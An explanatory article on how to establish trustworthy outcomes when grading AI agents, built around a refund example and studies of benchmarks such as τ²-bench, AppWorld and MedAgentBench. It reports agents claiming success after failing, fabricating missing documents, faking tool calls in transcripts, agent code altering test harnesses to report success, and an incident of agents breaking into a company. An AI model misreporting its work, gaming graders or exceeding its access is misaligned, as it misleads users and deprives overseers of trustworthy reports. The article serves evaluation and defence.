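# How to Obtain Trustworthy Outcomes for Grading the Work of AI Agents

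## What makes an outcome verified

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it use tools, working step by step to do things like search a database, run commands or send messages. Grading an agent's work means establishing what the work achieved and comparing that with what the task required. Developers do this to see whether a new version improves on the last, and companies do it before they let an agent interact with their customers. Researchers publish the results as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading procedure.

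*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's customer-service agent that told a customer it had updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card. The database had no record of it. Advani calls this false success, and it made up nearly half of the failures on the study's airline and retail tasks. A crash or a refusal brings in a human, but here the customer leaves satisfied and the money never arrives. Rereading the conversation would not reveal the error, so someone has to check the payment ledger carefully. For example, Gao (2026) asks in *AGENTEVAL* whether a refund agent moved money exactly once and changed only the order it had authority to change.

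The *outcome* is the result of the agent's work that matters for the task, such as whether a refund is in the ledger. The *claim* is the agent's own statement about the outcome, in a message, a report or a status field that it fills in. The *transcript* is the step-by-step record of the run, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and the replies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, makes the same distinction with a flight booking. The transcript may end with the agent saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A *grader*, which may be a program or a person, compares the outcome with a *reference*, such as an answer key, a set of tests, an official record or a later event. The grader then issues a *verdict* of pass, fail or undecided. Agents under test usually work in a *sandbox*, a confined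 computing environment that is often a container or a virtual machine. *Hidden data* are the expected answers and unreleased test inputs that the agent must not see.

### From work to score

The agent writes its own messages, chooses its own commands, and controls any notes or log files it keeps in the sandbox. The people who built the environment, not the agent, wrote the tools, but tools can be wrong. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked 34 tools in four benchmarks against their own descriptions and confirmed seven defects. One tool, in a simulated telephone company, adds data to a suspended line although its description requires an active one.

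These actions leave behind a state or a *submission*. In the refund case, the state is the contents of the ledger. In a programming task, the submission is the files that the evaluator takes from the sandbox after the agent has stopped. The agent's job is to shape these results, so its influence on them is legitimate. Problems come from anything else left behind, such as data from an earlier run. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tells benchmark builders to clear such data before each new task.

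The next step is measurement, in which someone queries the ledger, reads the files, or runs the submitted program and records its output. The evaluator controls a ledger query as long as the agent cannot alter the entries or the query. Running a program, however, lets the agent keep acting through its code after it has stopped working. That code can take over the test environment and send back whatever report the grader expects. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this problem.

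Measurement can also fail without the agent causing it. MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated electronic health record. When an agent sends a request to change a record, the software replies that the request executed successfully but changes nothing. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this simplification, but according to Bellibatlu and colleagues, nothing the agent reads mentions it, and the grader uses the reply as its evidence. For 60 of the 150 tasks that require an action, the graders check only the transcript. For the other 90, they also check stored state, but still rely on the transcript for the write itself. No clinical record changed in any of these tasks, so their published success rates, which range from 0 to 71.33 per cent across twelve models, measure whether the agent sent the right request.

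The grader then compares the measurement with the reference. Whoever wrote the reference can influence the result, and so can an agent that can read or edit it. An agent that finds the expected answer can repeat it without doing the work. Even if nobody has tampered with the reference, a match may not show that the agent has the ability being tested. The airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, include deliberately impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, for which the correct final state is the same as the initial one. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. They distinguish *outcome validity*, which holds when a positive result indicates that the task succeeded, from *task validity*, which holds when only an agent with the relevant ability can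 succeed. Verifying an outcome supports outcome validity but does not fix a task that an agent can pass with empty replies.

Anyone who controls the process in which the grader runs can change its verdict. A grader that must always choose between pass and fail will also sometimes give a definite verdict that the evidence doesn't support. Gao ran a set of tasks in which the agent needed a trusted reply to a question before it could know what document to produce, and then withheld the reply. A check on the final document alone failed all six runs that finished. A check on the full set of obligations failed one and left five unresolved, because nobody could determine the right document without the reply.

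Last, the verdict goes into a file or database, where anyone with write access can alter it. The operator of the test can also leave out the runs that went badly. The agent is therefore not the only party whose interests matter. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a procedure for auditing AI research agents. It assumes that whoever claims a discovery may act strategically, and it has an independent authority hold the sealed test and fix the records before the run begins.

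### The three conditions

An outcome is verified when all of the following hold:

1. The reference comes from a source independent of the agent.
2. Another party can recompute the result.
3. The agent, including any code it leaves behind, cannot write the result or the material from which the grader reads it.

Any one of the three can fail while the other two hold. Suppose an agent is asked to write a program that adds 20 per cent tax to invoices. It misreads the rate as 2 per cent and writes both the program and its tests with that rate. The evaluator freezes the program and the tests, runs them on a clean machine where the code cannot alter the verdict, and gets a pass. Anyone who repeats the run will get the same result. But because the tests contain the agent's misreading, the pass shows only that the program conforms to it.

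A reference should at least be independent of the agent, but independence is not enough to make an outcome verified. τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, grades its airline tasks by comparing the final database with the one that a correct sequence of actions produces. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the tool for cancelling a reservation never releases the seats, as its programmers had noted in the source code. The reference run uses the same tool, so both databases lack the seats and the comparison cannot reveal the fault, even though the agent influenced neither the tool nor the reference.

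For the second condition, suppose a supervisor opens the ledger of a test system, finds the refund and writes down "pass". The ledger is independent, and the agent can change neither it nor her note. A week later a technician wipes the test system, and after that nobody can tell whether she looked at the right customer. Mistakes of this general kind are not rare. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran each task's own grader on the saved work of five agents on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments. Each agent had between 15 and 24 recorded passes, of which between 2 and 9 came out as failures the second time, and one or two recorded failures came out as passes. On 11 of the tasks the grader could not be run offline, so the recorded scores for those tasks have to be taken on trust.

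How much must an evaluator keep? Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, a preprint from a small company, give an exact criterion. Let τ stand for a complete run, c(τ) for the true answer to the question at issue, and φ(τ) for the evidence that the evaluator retains. The evidence suffices if, for every two possible runs τ₁ and τ₂,

φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) implies c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

If the true answers for two runs differ, the evidence from those runs must differ too. The supervisor's note fails this test because she would write only "pass" both when there was a refund and when there wasn't but she misread the screen.

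Sometimes the evaluator cannot preserve the environment the agent worked in. *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, has a language model judge each run only from screenshots captured during it, since the live site may have changed by the time of grading. Others can then repeat the judgment, but they cannot check anything the screenshots leave out.

The third condition fails in a case that Houlamy and colleagues describe from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agent's changes affected the program that runs the tests, and that program then reported success whether or not the agent had solved the task. This happened even though the tests came from the benchmark, not the agent. If the evaluator has saved the submission, a second party can regrade it on a clean machine and discover the error. But nobody rechecks most scores, which is a reason to prevent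 such errors, for example by *split verification*. This method runs the submission in one environment and judges its outputs in another, and only the second environment holds the expected answers.

### Kinds of evidence

In practice, a grader works from evidence of the outcome and should first ask who could have written each piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Who can write it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
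| The agent's claim | The agent | That the agent made the statement |
| A log the agent can edit | The agent, its code and the host | That the file held these lines when somebody collected it |
| A log kept by the host | The host; the agent supplies only its own messages and requests | That these requests went out and these replies came back, if the host is honest |
| A recomputed result | The party that repeats the work; the agent's code too, if that code runs where the verdict is made | That this submission gives this result under the stated conditions |
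| The system of record | The organisation's authorised processes, sometimes on the agent's request | What the organisation itself holds to be the fact |

A *system of record* is the database or register that an organisation treats as authoritative for a fact, such as an airline's payment ledger. It is usually the best evidence available for refunds and bookings. Anthropic cites WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks whose graders check the data behind the web page to confirm that an order exists, because a confirmation page alone does not prove it. A search of the ledger can still be too narrow. Finding one payment of $686 does not rule out a second an hour later, so answering Gao's question of whether the money moved exactly once also requires a search for a second payment.

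Recomputation means deriving the result again from the submission, in an environment the agent did not prepare. It suits work that consists of files, such as a program, a table or a calculated value. It is less useful for the refund, where there is nothing to run again and the fact to check is in the ledger.

The host's log is easy to overrate because it can accurately record a false claim. MedAgentBench, for example, has an accurate record of a reply that falsely reports success. Signing such a log protects it against later changes but adds no information to it. Zhu and Chang tried to answer twelve questions about simulated sales using different kinds of records. They could answer none of them from a generic signed receipt, because it lacked the inputs needed to work out the answers.

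*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) contains instructions for checking an agent's work under which only commands with their visible output, or a state the checker can inspect directly, count as evidence. A summary of success doesn't count, even if it mentions that the tests passed. That is the right rule, but an agent's claim can be hard to recognise. Anthropic's sample grader for a refund task requires, among other things, a ticket with the status "resolved" and a refund with the status "processed". If the agent sets the ticket's status itself, the first check only reads the agent's claim from a database. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a supervisor's database. Advani compared these entries with separate tests of what had changed in the apps. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success"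 every time they finished, regardless of what the tests found.

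## Why an agent's report and log do not settle the outcome

An agent's claim of success would be fairly good evidence if agents rarely claimed success after failing. Advani measured how often they do this in 9,876 graded runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Eight models produced the runs, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's grader had passed 8,146 runs and failed 1,730.

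### How often agents claim success after failing

Advani had a program search the closing message of each failed run for two lists of phrases. "Successfully", "has been", "you are all set" and similar wording counted as a claim of completion. "I cannot", "shall I proceed" and any mention of a transfer to a human counted as an admission. The program labeled a run a false success if the message matched only the first list, and an honest failure if it matched only the second. It found 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, and left the other 361 runs as ambiguous because their messages matched both lists or neither.

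Phrase lists are crude, so a human reader classified 200 of these runs, 100 of each kind, before seeing the program's label. The reader and the program agreed on 91.5 per cent. The labels are therefore a decent record of what the agents said, but not everything the agents said was necessarily false. A failing grade only means that the final state differed from the expected one. An agent that cancels a booking, truthfully says so and forgets the customer's second request is also counted as a false success.

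Some of the 8,146 passes may also involve false claims, because the grader may have passed work it should have failed. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of the graders of several benchmarks, found that 57 of 146 τ²-bench tasks had checks that were too weak. On 33 of them the grader accepted work that was nearly right, and on the other 24 the database comparison passed an agent that did nothing.

| Setting | All runs | Failed runs counted | False successes, share of these failures | False successes, share of all runs |
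|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | about 11% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 3,510 | 1,879 | 75.8% | about 41% |

Advani reports percentages as shares of failures. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows that about one run in ten in the airline and retail domains ended in a false success.

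In AppWorld, the agent's status entry is itself the claim, so no phrase list is needed to identify it. Advani started from 8,190 published runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder. The study dropped the two agent designs that never wrote "fail", along with every run that stopped without writing anything. That left 1,879 runs, all of them failures, and in 1,425 of them (75.8 per cent) the agent had written "success". If the 1,042 silent runs of the same two designs had counted as failures, the share would have been about 49 per cent.

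Someone deciding whether to believe an entry needs to know how often a "success" is false. By the counts in Advani's appendix, 71 per cent of the 2,014 "success" entries from these two designs were false, while all 454 "fail" entries agreed with the tests.

The four AppWorld models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer versions have replaced most of the τ²-bench models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a narrower kind of claim, that the agent had reviewed every file it was given. The study had twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, review sets of files, and compared each agent's report with a record of which files' contents had reached it. In 774 of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8 per cent of those runs it still claimed a complete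 review, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap. The agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects planted in the files, against 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates do not carry over to agent work in general, but they do show that the problem persists in newer models.

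An evaluator also cannot discount every agent's claims by the same amount, because the rate of false claims varies by model. In Advani's τ²-bench data, the share of failures in which the agent made a false claim ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Figures from real use are harder to interpret. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents and identifies 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58 per cent of these episodes, and that share grew over time. But the count includes only episodes in which the developer noticed a problem and complained, so it omits the worst false successes, which nobody notices.

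### Why reading the transcript did not help

A common remedy is an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges, each with five different prompts, on about 300 τ²-bench runs. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are all old by now.

The study measures them by AUROC, which shows how well a score separates two groups. Let s be the judge's score for how likely a run is to have failed, F a false success picked at random and T a true success picked at random. Then

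AUROC = P(s(F) > s(T)) + ½ P(s(F) = s(T)).

A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result of any configuration was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani had removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. GPT-4o scored 0.488 with the whole transcript. Sonnet did no better (0.632) when it also had the full task specification, including the expected actions, so a lack of information about the task doesn't explain the low scores.

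According to Advani, the judges took confident wording as a sign of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs in which the agent claimed completion 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which it admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. A small experiment supports this explanation. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures to assert success, and the rest of the transcript stayed the same. Two judges each changed their answer on 11 of 45 runs.

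AppWorld agents write no closing message, and Advani thinks the judges there favored long sequences of actions. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists the same bias, a preference for the longer transcript even when the extra steps add nothing. But AppWorld offers little evidence for it. On easy tasks, the false successes averaged 23 calls and the honest failures 37. Advani showed the judges 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. Every run had failed, so a perfect judge of completion would have given them all the same mark, for an AUROC of 0.5. The best AppWorld score, 0.54, therefore doesn't measure how well a judge recognizes completed tasks. The test does show that some judges found the false successes more convincing than the honest failures. Sonnet's score fell to 0.274 when the prompt included a reminder that reading data cannot complete a task that requires a change.

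Judges do better when the gap is visible in the transcript. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the LLM judge could generally identify agents that claimed success without having made the tool calls the task required. τ²-bench can be harder, because an agent may have made the right kind of call with the wrong values, and the judge has to work out what the right values were. A newer judge might do this more often, but there is little reason to have a model infer a fact from a conversation when anyone can query the database that contains it.

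Advani also trained simple text classifiers, which count words and word pairs, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn from labelled runs which counts go with false success. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data, and they take about a millisecond per run. Suppose 70 of 1,000 runs that look finished are false successes, roughly the proportion in the τ²-bench data. If the classifier flags the 100 most suspicious runs, it will catch about 50 of the false successes and miss about 20.

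That is useful for deciding which runs a person should check first, which is the only use Advani recommends. If it were used as a verdict, it would be wrong about half of the runs it flags. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of one domain. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not much better than the best judge, which had no training on such runs. A new domain needs 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind, and somebody has to establish the outcomes of those runs by other means.

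Two of the study's comparisons make the classifiers look better than they are. Advani reports that when a tenth of the runs are flagged, the classifier finds 72 per cent of the false successes and the best judge finds 13 per cent. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7 per cent of the classifier's test runs and about 45 per cent of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 22 per cent of them by flagging a tenth of its runs. The second comparison, an AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld, comes from separating false successes from honest failures among runs that had all failed, and the agent's status entry already records that distinction.

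All of this assumes that the transcript is complete and genuine. Tang and colleagues found that their extraction program sometimes attributed failures to agents without enough evidence in the logs, because project files or tool calls were missing from them. Transcripts can also contain forgeries. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts (cited by Smyth and colleagues).

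### When someone else can see the state

In telecom, where the simulated customer can check the facts directly, only 15 of the 442 failed runs were false successes. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gave this customer 30 tools for inspecting and changing a simulated phone. Airline and retail customers have no tools and know only what the agent tells them.

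One of the published telecom conversations shows how this could prevent an agent from falsely claiming success. The customer has no signal and is told to consider the problem solved only when the phone's status bar shows one. The agent suggests turning off airplane mode. The customer does so, checks the status bar and reports that there is still no signal, so the agent moves on to the SIM card. In the airline domain, an agent could have announced success after the first step and the customer would have accepted it.

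Advani treats this as a hypothesis, which is right, because telecom differs from the other domains in several further ways:

- The customer carries out many of the repairs, so the agent has fewer actions of its own to make claims about.
- The phrase lists contain a lot about refunds, bookings and orders, and might miss a false claim about a phone.
- Some telecom tasks can only end in a transfer to a human. Any mention of a transfer keeps a failed run out of the false successes.
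- The simulated customers behave better. Barres and colleagues found errors by the customer in 16 per cent of telecom conversations, against 40 per cent in retail and 47 per cent in airline.

There is also only one such domain, with 15 cases. A direct test, which neither study ran, would keep the telecom tasks the same but remove the customer's view of the phone. If false claims then became common, that would be good evidence that the second party had been preventing them.

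An evaluator can use a second party to check an agent's work without knowing whether this makes agents more truthful. *StateAct* (2026), a design for agents that operate computers, has a separate checker that starts when the agent says it has finished. The checker receives the task instruction and can inspect the machine but not edit anything. It never sees the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so its decision doesn't rest on what the agent says. The telecom customer, by contrast, hears the agent's account as well as seeing the phone. StateAct's checker has to find the file or database named in the task by itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If something is missing, the agent gets up to three rounds to fix it.

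### Four reasons for a wrong claim

The simplest reason is an *unchecked action*, where the agent does something, assumes it worked and reports it as done. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes an agent booking flights on a website. It clicked, waited, and announced a result without taking the snapshot that would have shown what was on the page. It then entered two flights in a real calendar as "confirmed", with a reservation number, so the calendar appeared to record bookings that the agent had only assumed were made.

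An agent may also *misread the tool result*. In the retail domain of τ²-bench, a successful request to return goods changes the order's status to "return requested". An agent that takes this to mean the money has been refunded will wrongly tell the customer so, even though it consulted the database.

A *fabricated value* is something the agent made up to fill a gap. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave eleven models 200 tasks that they could not properly complete, for example because the tool for reading a file was broken. When the file would not open, Kimi K2 failed to report the problem in 97.5 per cent of cases, and GPT-4.1, the best model, in 27.5 per cent. In tasks that required a download, some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and answered questions from it.

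The last possibility is a *knowing falsehood*, in which the agent has the truth available and reports something else. The faked tool calls in METR's investigation come closest to this, since according to Smyth and colleagues the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts. Most other evidence is weaker than the vocabulary suggests. Guo and colleagues speak of deception, but they define it by comparing two assessments. Let g be the task, R the agent's final report and τ the full record of the run, and let Φ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Deception then means that

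Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

or in words, that the report looks like a success and the run was not one. An agent that misread a status field satisfies this just as well as one that lied. Guo and colleagues accept this, and say that the definition does not presuppose a malicious policy.

Even a model's written reasoning may not show why it falsely reported success. Advani found that when Qwen3-Max-Thinking did this, it tended to argue that the requested action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. That argument could reflect carelessness or be an excuse.

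If the refund is missing from the ledger, the verdict is fail in all four cases, so the grader does not have to decide which one occurred or what the agent believed. The cause does matter to the people who have to repair the agent. They might make it check its actions, or make a tool's replies clearer. If the agent fabricates results or fakes records, they also have to look at what its training rewarded.

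Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward reports that look successful without checking whether the work was done. OpenAI gave the same explanation for false claims by its model o3, and says it reduced them by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs in the file reviews. If the explanation is correct, a grader that accepts claims without checking them not only gives wrong scores but also, when its verdicts are used for training, teaches the next model to make more false claims.

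### What claims and transcripts are good for

An agent's claim often helps the grader decide where to look. "I have refunded $686 to your card" gives an amount and a destination, so the grader can search the ledger quickly, but the search must also cover what the agent did not mention. A complete transcript kept by the host can also show that the agent did not do a task, if the task requires a change and the transcript contains no call that could have made one. An agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than a claim of success, judging by the 454 correct "fail" entries in AppWorld, so a team with little time can check the runs with admitted failures last.

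Transcripts are also the best material for explaining a failure. The ledger shows that the refund is missing, but only the transcript can show whether the agent never called the refund tool, called it for the wrong customer, or received an error and ignored it. The model's reasoning, when available, can also help explain the failure. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which monitors that read a model's reasoning far outperformed monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. The Qwen traces, however, are a reason to read such reasoning with some suspicion.

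Finally, to measure whether an agent reports honestly, an evaluator has to compare its claims with an outcome from another source. If the outcome came from the agent's own report, the two would always agree. In *From Language to Action* (2026), a study of simulated robots, the simulator recorded where the objects were when the agent declared the task finished. Every model that failed any trials sometimes reported success when it had failed, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial. When the work consists of files, the evaluator can get the outcome by regrading the saved submission.

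## Stating the outcome so that it can be checked

Before a grader can check the outcome, someone has to write down which outcome the task requires. The instruction "Refund the customer for order 4471" is clear enough for an agent to follow, but it doesn't tell a grader whether to accept a refund to the wrong card or a correct refund made twice. Evaluators need to decide these questions before any run, because afterwards they will know which answers would help the agent.

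A checkable condition specifies five things:

1. The object that must change, for example the ledger entries for one order.
2. The final value it must have, or every value that would be acceptable.
3. What must stay unchanged.
4. When the grader reads the state.
5. What evidence to keep, so that someone else can repeat the reading.

Choosing the object needs the most care, because software often has a field that is easily mistaken for the outcome. AgentDojo, a benchmark for the security of tool-using agents, includes a tool that cancels calendar events. According to its description, a cancelled event will no longer appear in the calendar, but Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the tool only changes the event's status, and that both tools for listing events still return it. A grader that reads the status would pass the run even though the user still sees the meeting. Refunds have the same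 problem. In a study of returns in τ-bench's retail tasks, Gao checked the order's status, the returned items and the refund method, but notes that these do not establish that any money was paid.

A condition also has to be written before the agent starts, and the agent should not see it. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes 40 tasks built this way, involving calendars, email, notes and files. Each task has a set of acceptable final states, and a run succeeds if it ends in one of them with the relevant existing data intact. The agent sees only the request and the starting environment. When it finishes, the evaluator takes a snapshot and a program compares it with the hidden target. The checking process also rebuilds each starting environment twice and compares the copies, since a difference between start and finish means little if the start varies. Even with a language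 model doing most of the writing, a task took one to two hours to build, cost $35 to $40, and needed 2.67 rounds of repair on average.

### The refund, clause by clause

Suppose a customer has returned order 4471 and the shop owes her $245 on the card she paid with. Let L₀ be the shop's ledger just before the run and L₁ the ledger when the grader reads it. Let O₀(k) and O₁(k) be the record of order k at the same two moments. The run passes if

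L₁ = L₀ ∪ {r}, where r is a new refund of $245 for order 4471 to the original card, and

O₁(k) = O₀(k) for every order k other than 4471.

Every ledger entry has its own number, so a repeated payment would add a second new entry and make the first equation false. The table shows what happens when an evaluator leaves out just one requirement.

| Requirement left out | A wrong run that then passes |
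|---|---|
| There is a refund | The agent pays nothing and tells the customer that the money is on its way |
| The amount is $245 | The agent refunds $24.50 |
| The money goes to the original card | The agent refunds a different customer with a similar name |
| The entry is new | The agent does nothing, and the grader finds a payment left over from an earlier test |
| There is no second payment | The refund tool times out after paying, the agent tries again, and the customer receives $490 |
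| No other order changes | The agent makes the refund and also cancels the customer's next order |
| The grader reads after the payment has settled | The payment is pending during grading, and the bank later rejects it |

Leaving out the evidence prevents anyone from finding out later whether a wrong run passed, though it doesn't itself make one pass. For the refund, the evaluator should keep both copies of the ledger and the order records, the query, the time of reading, and the version of the condition, which is easy to forget. Gao made eight differently edited copies of the evidence from each of six runs. A check that the files were intact accepted 36 of the 48 copies. The contents of those 36 were consistent, but they no longer matched the specification, settings or run to which the verdict belonged.

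This condition still doesn't restrict what happens to order 4471 itself, so an agent could make the refund, erase the delivery address and pass. The evaluator should list the fields of that order that may change and require the rest to stay the same. In a test shop, only the agent makes changes, so the condition can require that nothing else in the ledger changed. In a real shop, other customers get refunds during the run, so the grader can check only entries for this order and entries made under the agent's credentials. It could then miss a payment that another process made because of something the agent did.

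Evaluators must decide for themselves whether some results should pass. For example, an agent might pay a customer twice, notice, and reverse the second payment. The customer ends up with $245, but the ledger has three new entries, so the run fails under the current condition. An evaluator who would accept that result should say so beforehand.

There is little evidence on how often the additional clauses catch errors. Gao's refund tasks required exactly the declared refund and no change to unrelated orders. They also included a planned fault that rolls back an action, which could lead an agent to pay twice. All eight runs passed, both on the full set of requirements and on the goal alone. Eight runs by two models are too few to show that double payments are rare, and the extra clauses require only a few more queries.

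### State, request and reply

A grader can read the state the run left behind, the call the agent issued, or the text that came back. For the refund, these are the ledger, a request to pay $245, and a message saying that the payment went through.

MedAgentBench, the health-record benchmark whose software reports changes it never makes, shows the problem with grading an agent's request. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that none of its graders reads the record back after a request, so they can check the change only by comparing the content of the request with the expected content. A real record system might reject the request, store only part of it or file it twice, and the score would be the same.

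The MedAgentBench paper describes these checks as verifying the content of requests. But it combines the resulting score with the success rate on questions into an overall figure, 69.67 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which a reader could easily take to include records successfully changed. The obvious fix is to send each change to a copy of the records and read it back with a separate query. Rewriting the grader to run that query, without also sending the changes, would make every run fail. Bellibatlu and colleagues would also accept changing the description instead of the code, because they consider a simplification harmless if the agent can see it.

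A request can also lead a grader to fail a run wrongly. In one of Gao's runs, the agent asked to close a support ticket but named the wrong person as the one resolving it. The system refused the request and changed nothing. The agent then sent a correct request, which succeeded. A grader that counted every request as a completed action would have failed this run for closing the ticket under the wrong name, even though the system never made that change.

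Command logs have the same weakness. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, gave credit for one type of database attack if a certain command appeared in the database's log. A command can appear there without being executed, and Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw in the check inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

Replies are the least reliable of the three as evidence of a change. AgentDojo's tool for renting a car leaves the end time out of the stored reservation but repeats it in the confirmation, so the reservation looks complete to anyone who reads the confirmation. No task in the benchmark uses this tool, so the fault affects no scores. Bellibatlu and colleagues examined all 25 AgentDojo tools that change something and found at least five that did not work as described. The true number may be higher, because their checker missed most of the faults they planted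 to test it. A grader still has to read the reply when the reply is the outcome, as when a customer asks which flight is cheapest.

The final state is the best of the three for establishing what changed, but it doesn't show how the change came about. Bellibatlu and colleagues demonstrated this with the τ²-bench tool that adds data to a suspended phone line, contrary to its description. They edited the reference solutions of 1,120 tasks, inserting a step that suspended the line before the data was added and another that restored it afterwards. The benchmark's grader gave all 1,120 runs full marks, but every run failed once they repaired the tool to refuse suspended lines. The grader had checked the line's final state, which was correct, and couldn't detect that the data had been added when the rules forbade it. None of the benchmark's original reference solutions adds data to a suspended line,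 and nobody knows how often agents do. Still, if a task has a rule about the order of events, the condition needs a clause about that order, and the grader needs a log kept by the host to check it against. For order 4471, such a clause would be "The shop approved the return before the refund went out."

### All acceptable end states, and none that is too easy

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in July 2025, is the most widely applicable set of rules for writing such conditions. They drew it up from 17 benchmarks in use at the large AI companies, from known faults in them, and from their own experience. One part concerns the task and another the reporting of results. The part on outcomes has separate checks for text answers, program tests and changes of state. For changes of state there are three:

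- The expected result includes every state that a successful run could reach.
- The comparison covers state that should not change as well as state that should.
- The expected state is complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to produce it.

Failing the first check leads to false fails. If the shop's policy lets a customer choose between her card and store credit, a condition that mentions only the card will fail an agent that gave her the credit she asked for. The same thing happens with answers. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, asks for the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one, and a comparison with a single stored result will reject one of them. (The stored result can also simply be wrong, which is a separate problem.)

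The first check can conflict with the second. The simplest way to make sure that nothing else changed is to compare the entire database with the expected one, as τ²-bench does for its airline tasks. But then any difference fails the run, even a harmless one. Listing the protected fields takes longer, but it lets the evaluator allow harmless differences.

Zhu and colleagues scored ten benchmarks against the checklist. Seven had flaws in how they graded outcomes, seven had flaws in their tasks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. WebArena, τ-bench, and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, are the three that compare states. WebArena and OSWorld failed the check on unrelated state, so an agent in OSWorld could do something harmful outside its task and still pass. τ-bench passed that check but failed the one on trivial success.

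The τ-bench failure comes from its impossible requests. The empty agent that passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks passed only 6 per cent of the retail tasks. A few other tasks are graded only on whether the agent's reply contains a piece of text, so an agent that output all the data it had did slightly better, passing 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the retail tasks. Both agents beat the agent built on GPT-4o on the airline tasks, where it scored 35 per cent. τ-bench also measures reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. A real agent's score falls as k grows, but the empty agent's stays at 38 per cent on the airline tasks, so the empty agent compares better with real agents as k grows.

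The 38 per cent is better understood as a floor, the score an agent gets for doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues call it an overestimate, which isn't quite right for a real agent, because one that reads the ticket rules and correctly refuses also passes those tasks, and deserves to. An airline score means little to a reader who doesn't know the floor, though the problem is much smaller for retail. The checklist asks developers to find the floor by running an empty agent and to publish its score. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, had reported anything similar.

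A better remedy is to specify what the agent must do when it refuses a request. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the condition could require that the ledger is unchanged, that the host's log shows the agent looked up that ticket, and that the reply tells the customer she will get no refund. An agent that does nothing would fail the last two requirements.

Zhu and colleagues caution that their findings apply to the versions they examined. The successor, τ²-bench, grades its new telecom tasks by specific assertions about the state of the phone and the line. But it kept the database comparison for airline tasks, and the Veritas audit showed that, on some tasks, such comparisons still pass an agent that does nothing. The audit's count covers the whole benchmark, so it doesn't show whether such an agent would now pass more or less than 38 per cent of the airline tasks.

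### When the evidence is missing

Suppose the payment system is down when the grader tries to read the ledger. The agent may or may not have made the refund. A grader that can record only pass or fail will probably fail the agent because of a fault in the evaluator's equipment, since it looked for a refund and did not find one.

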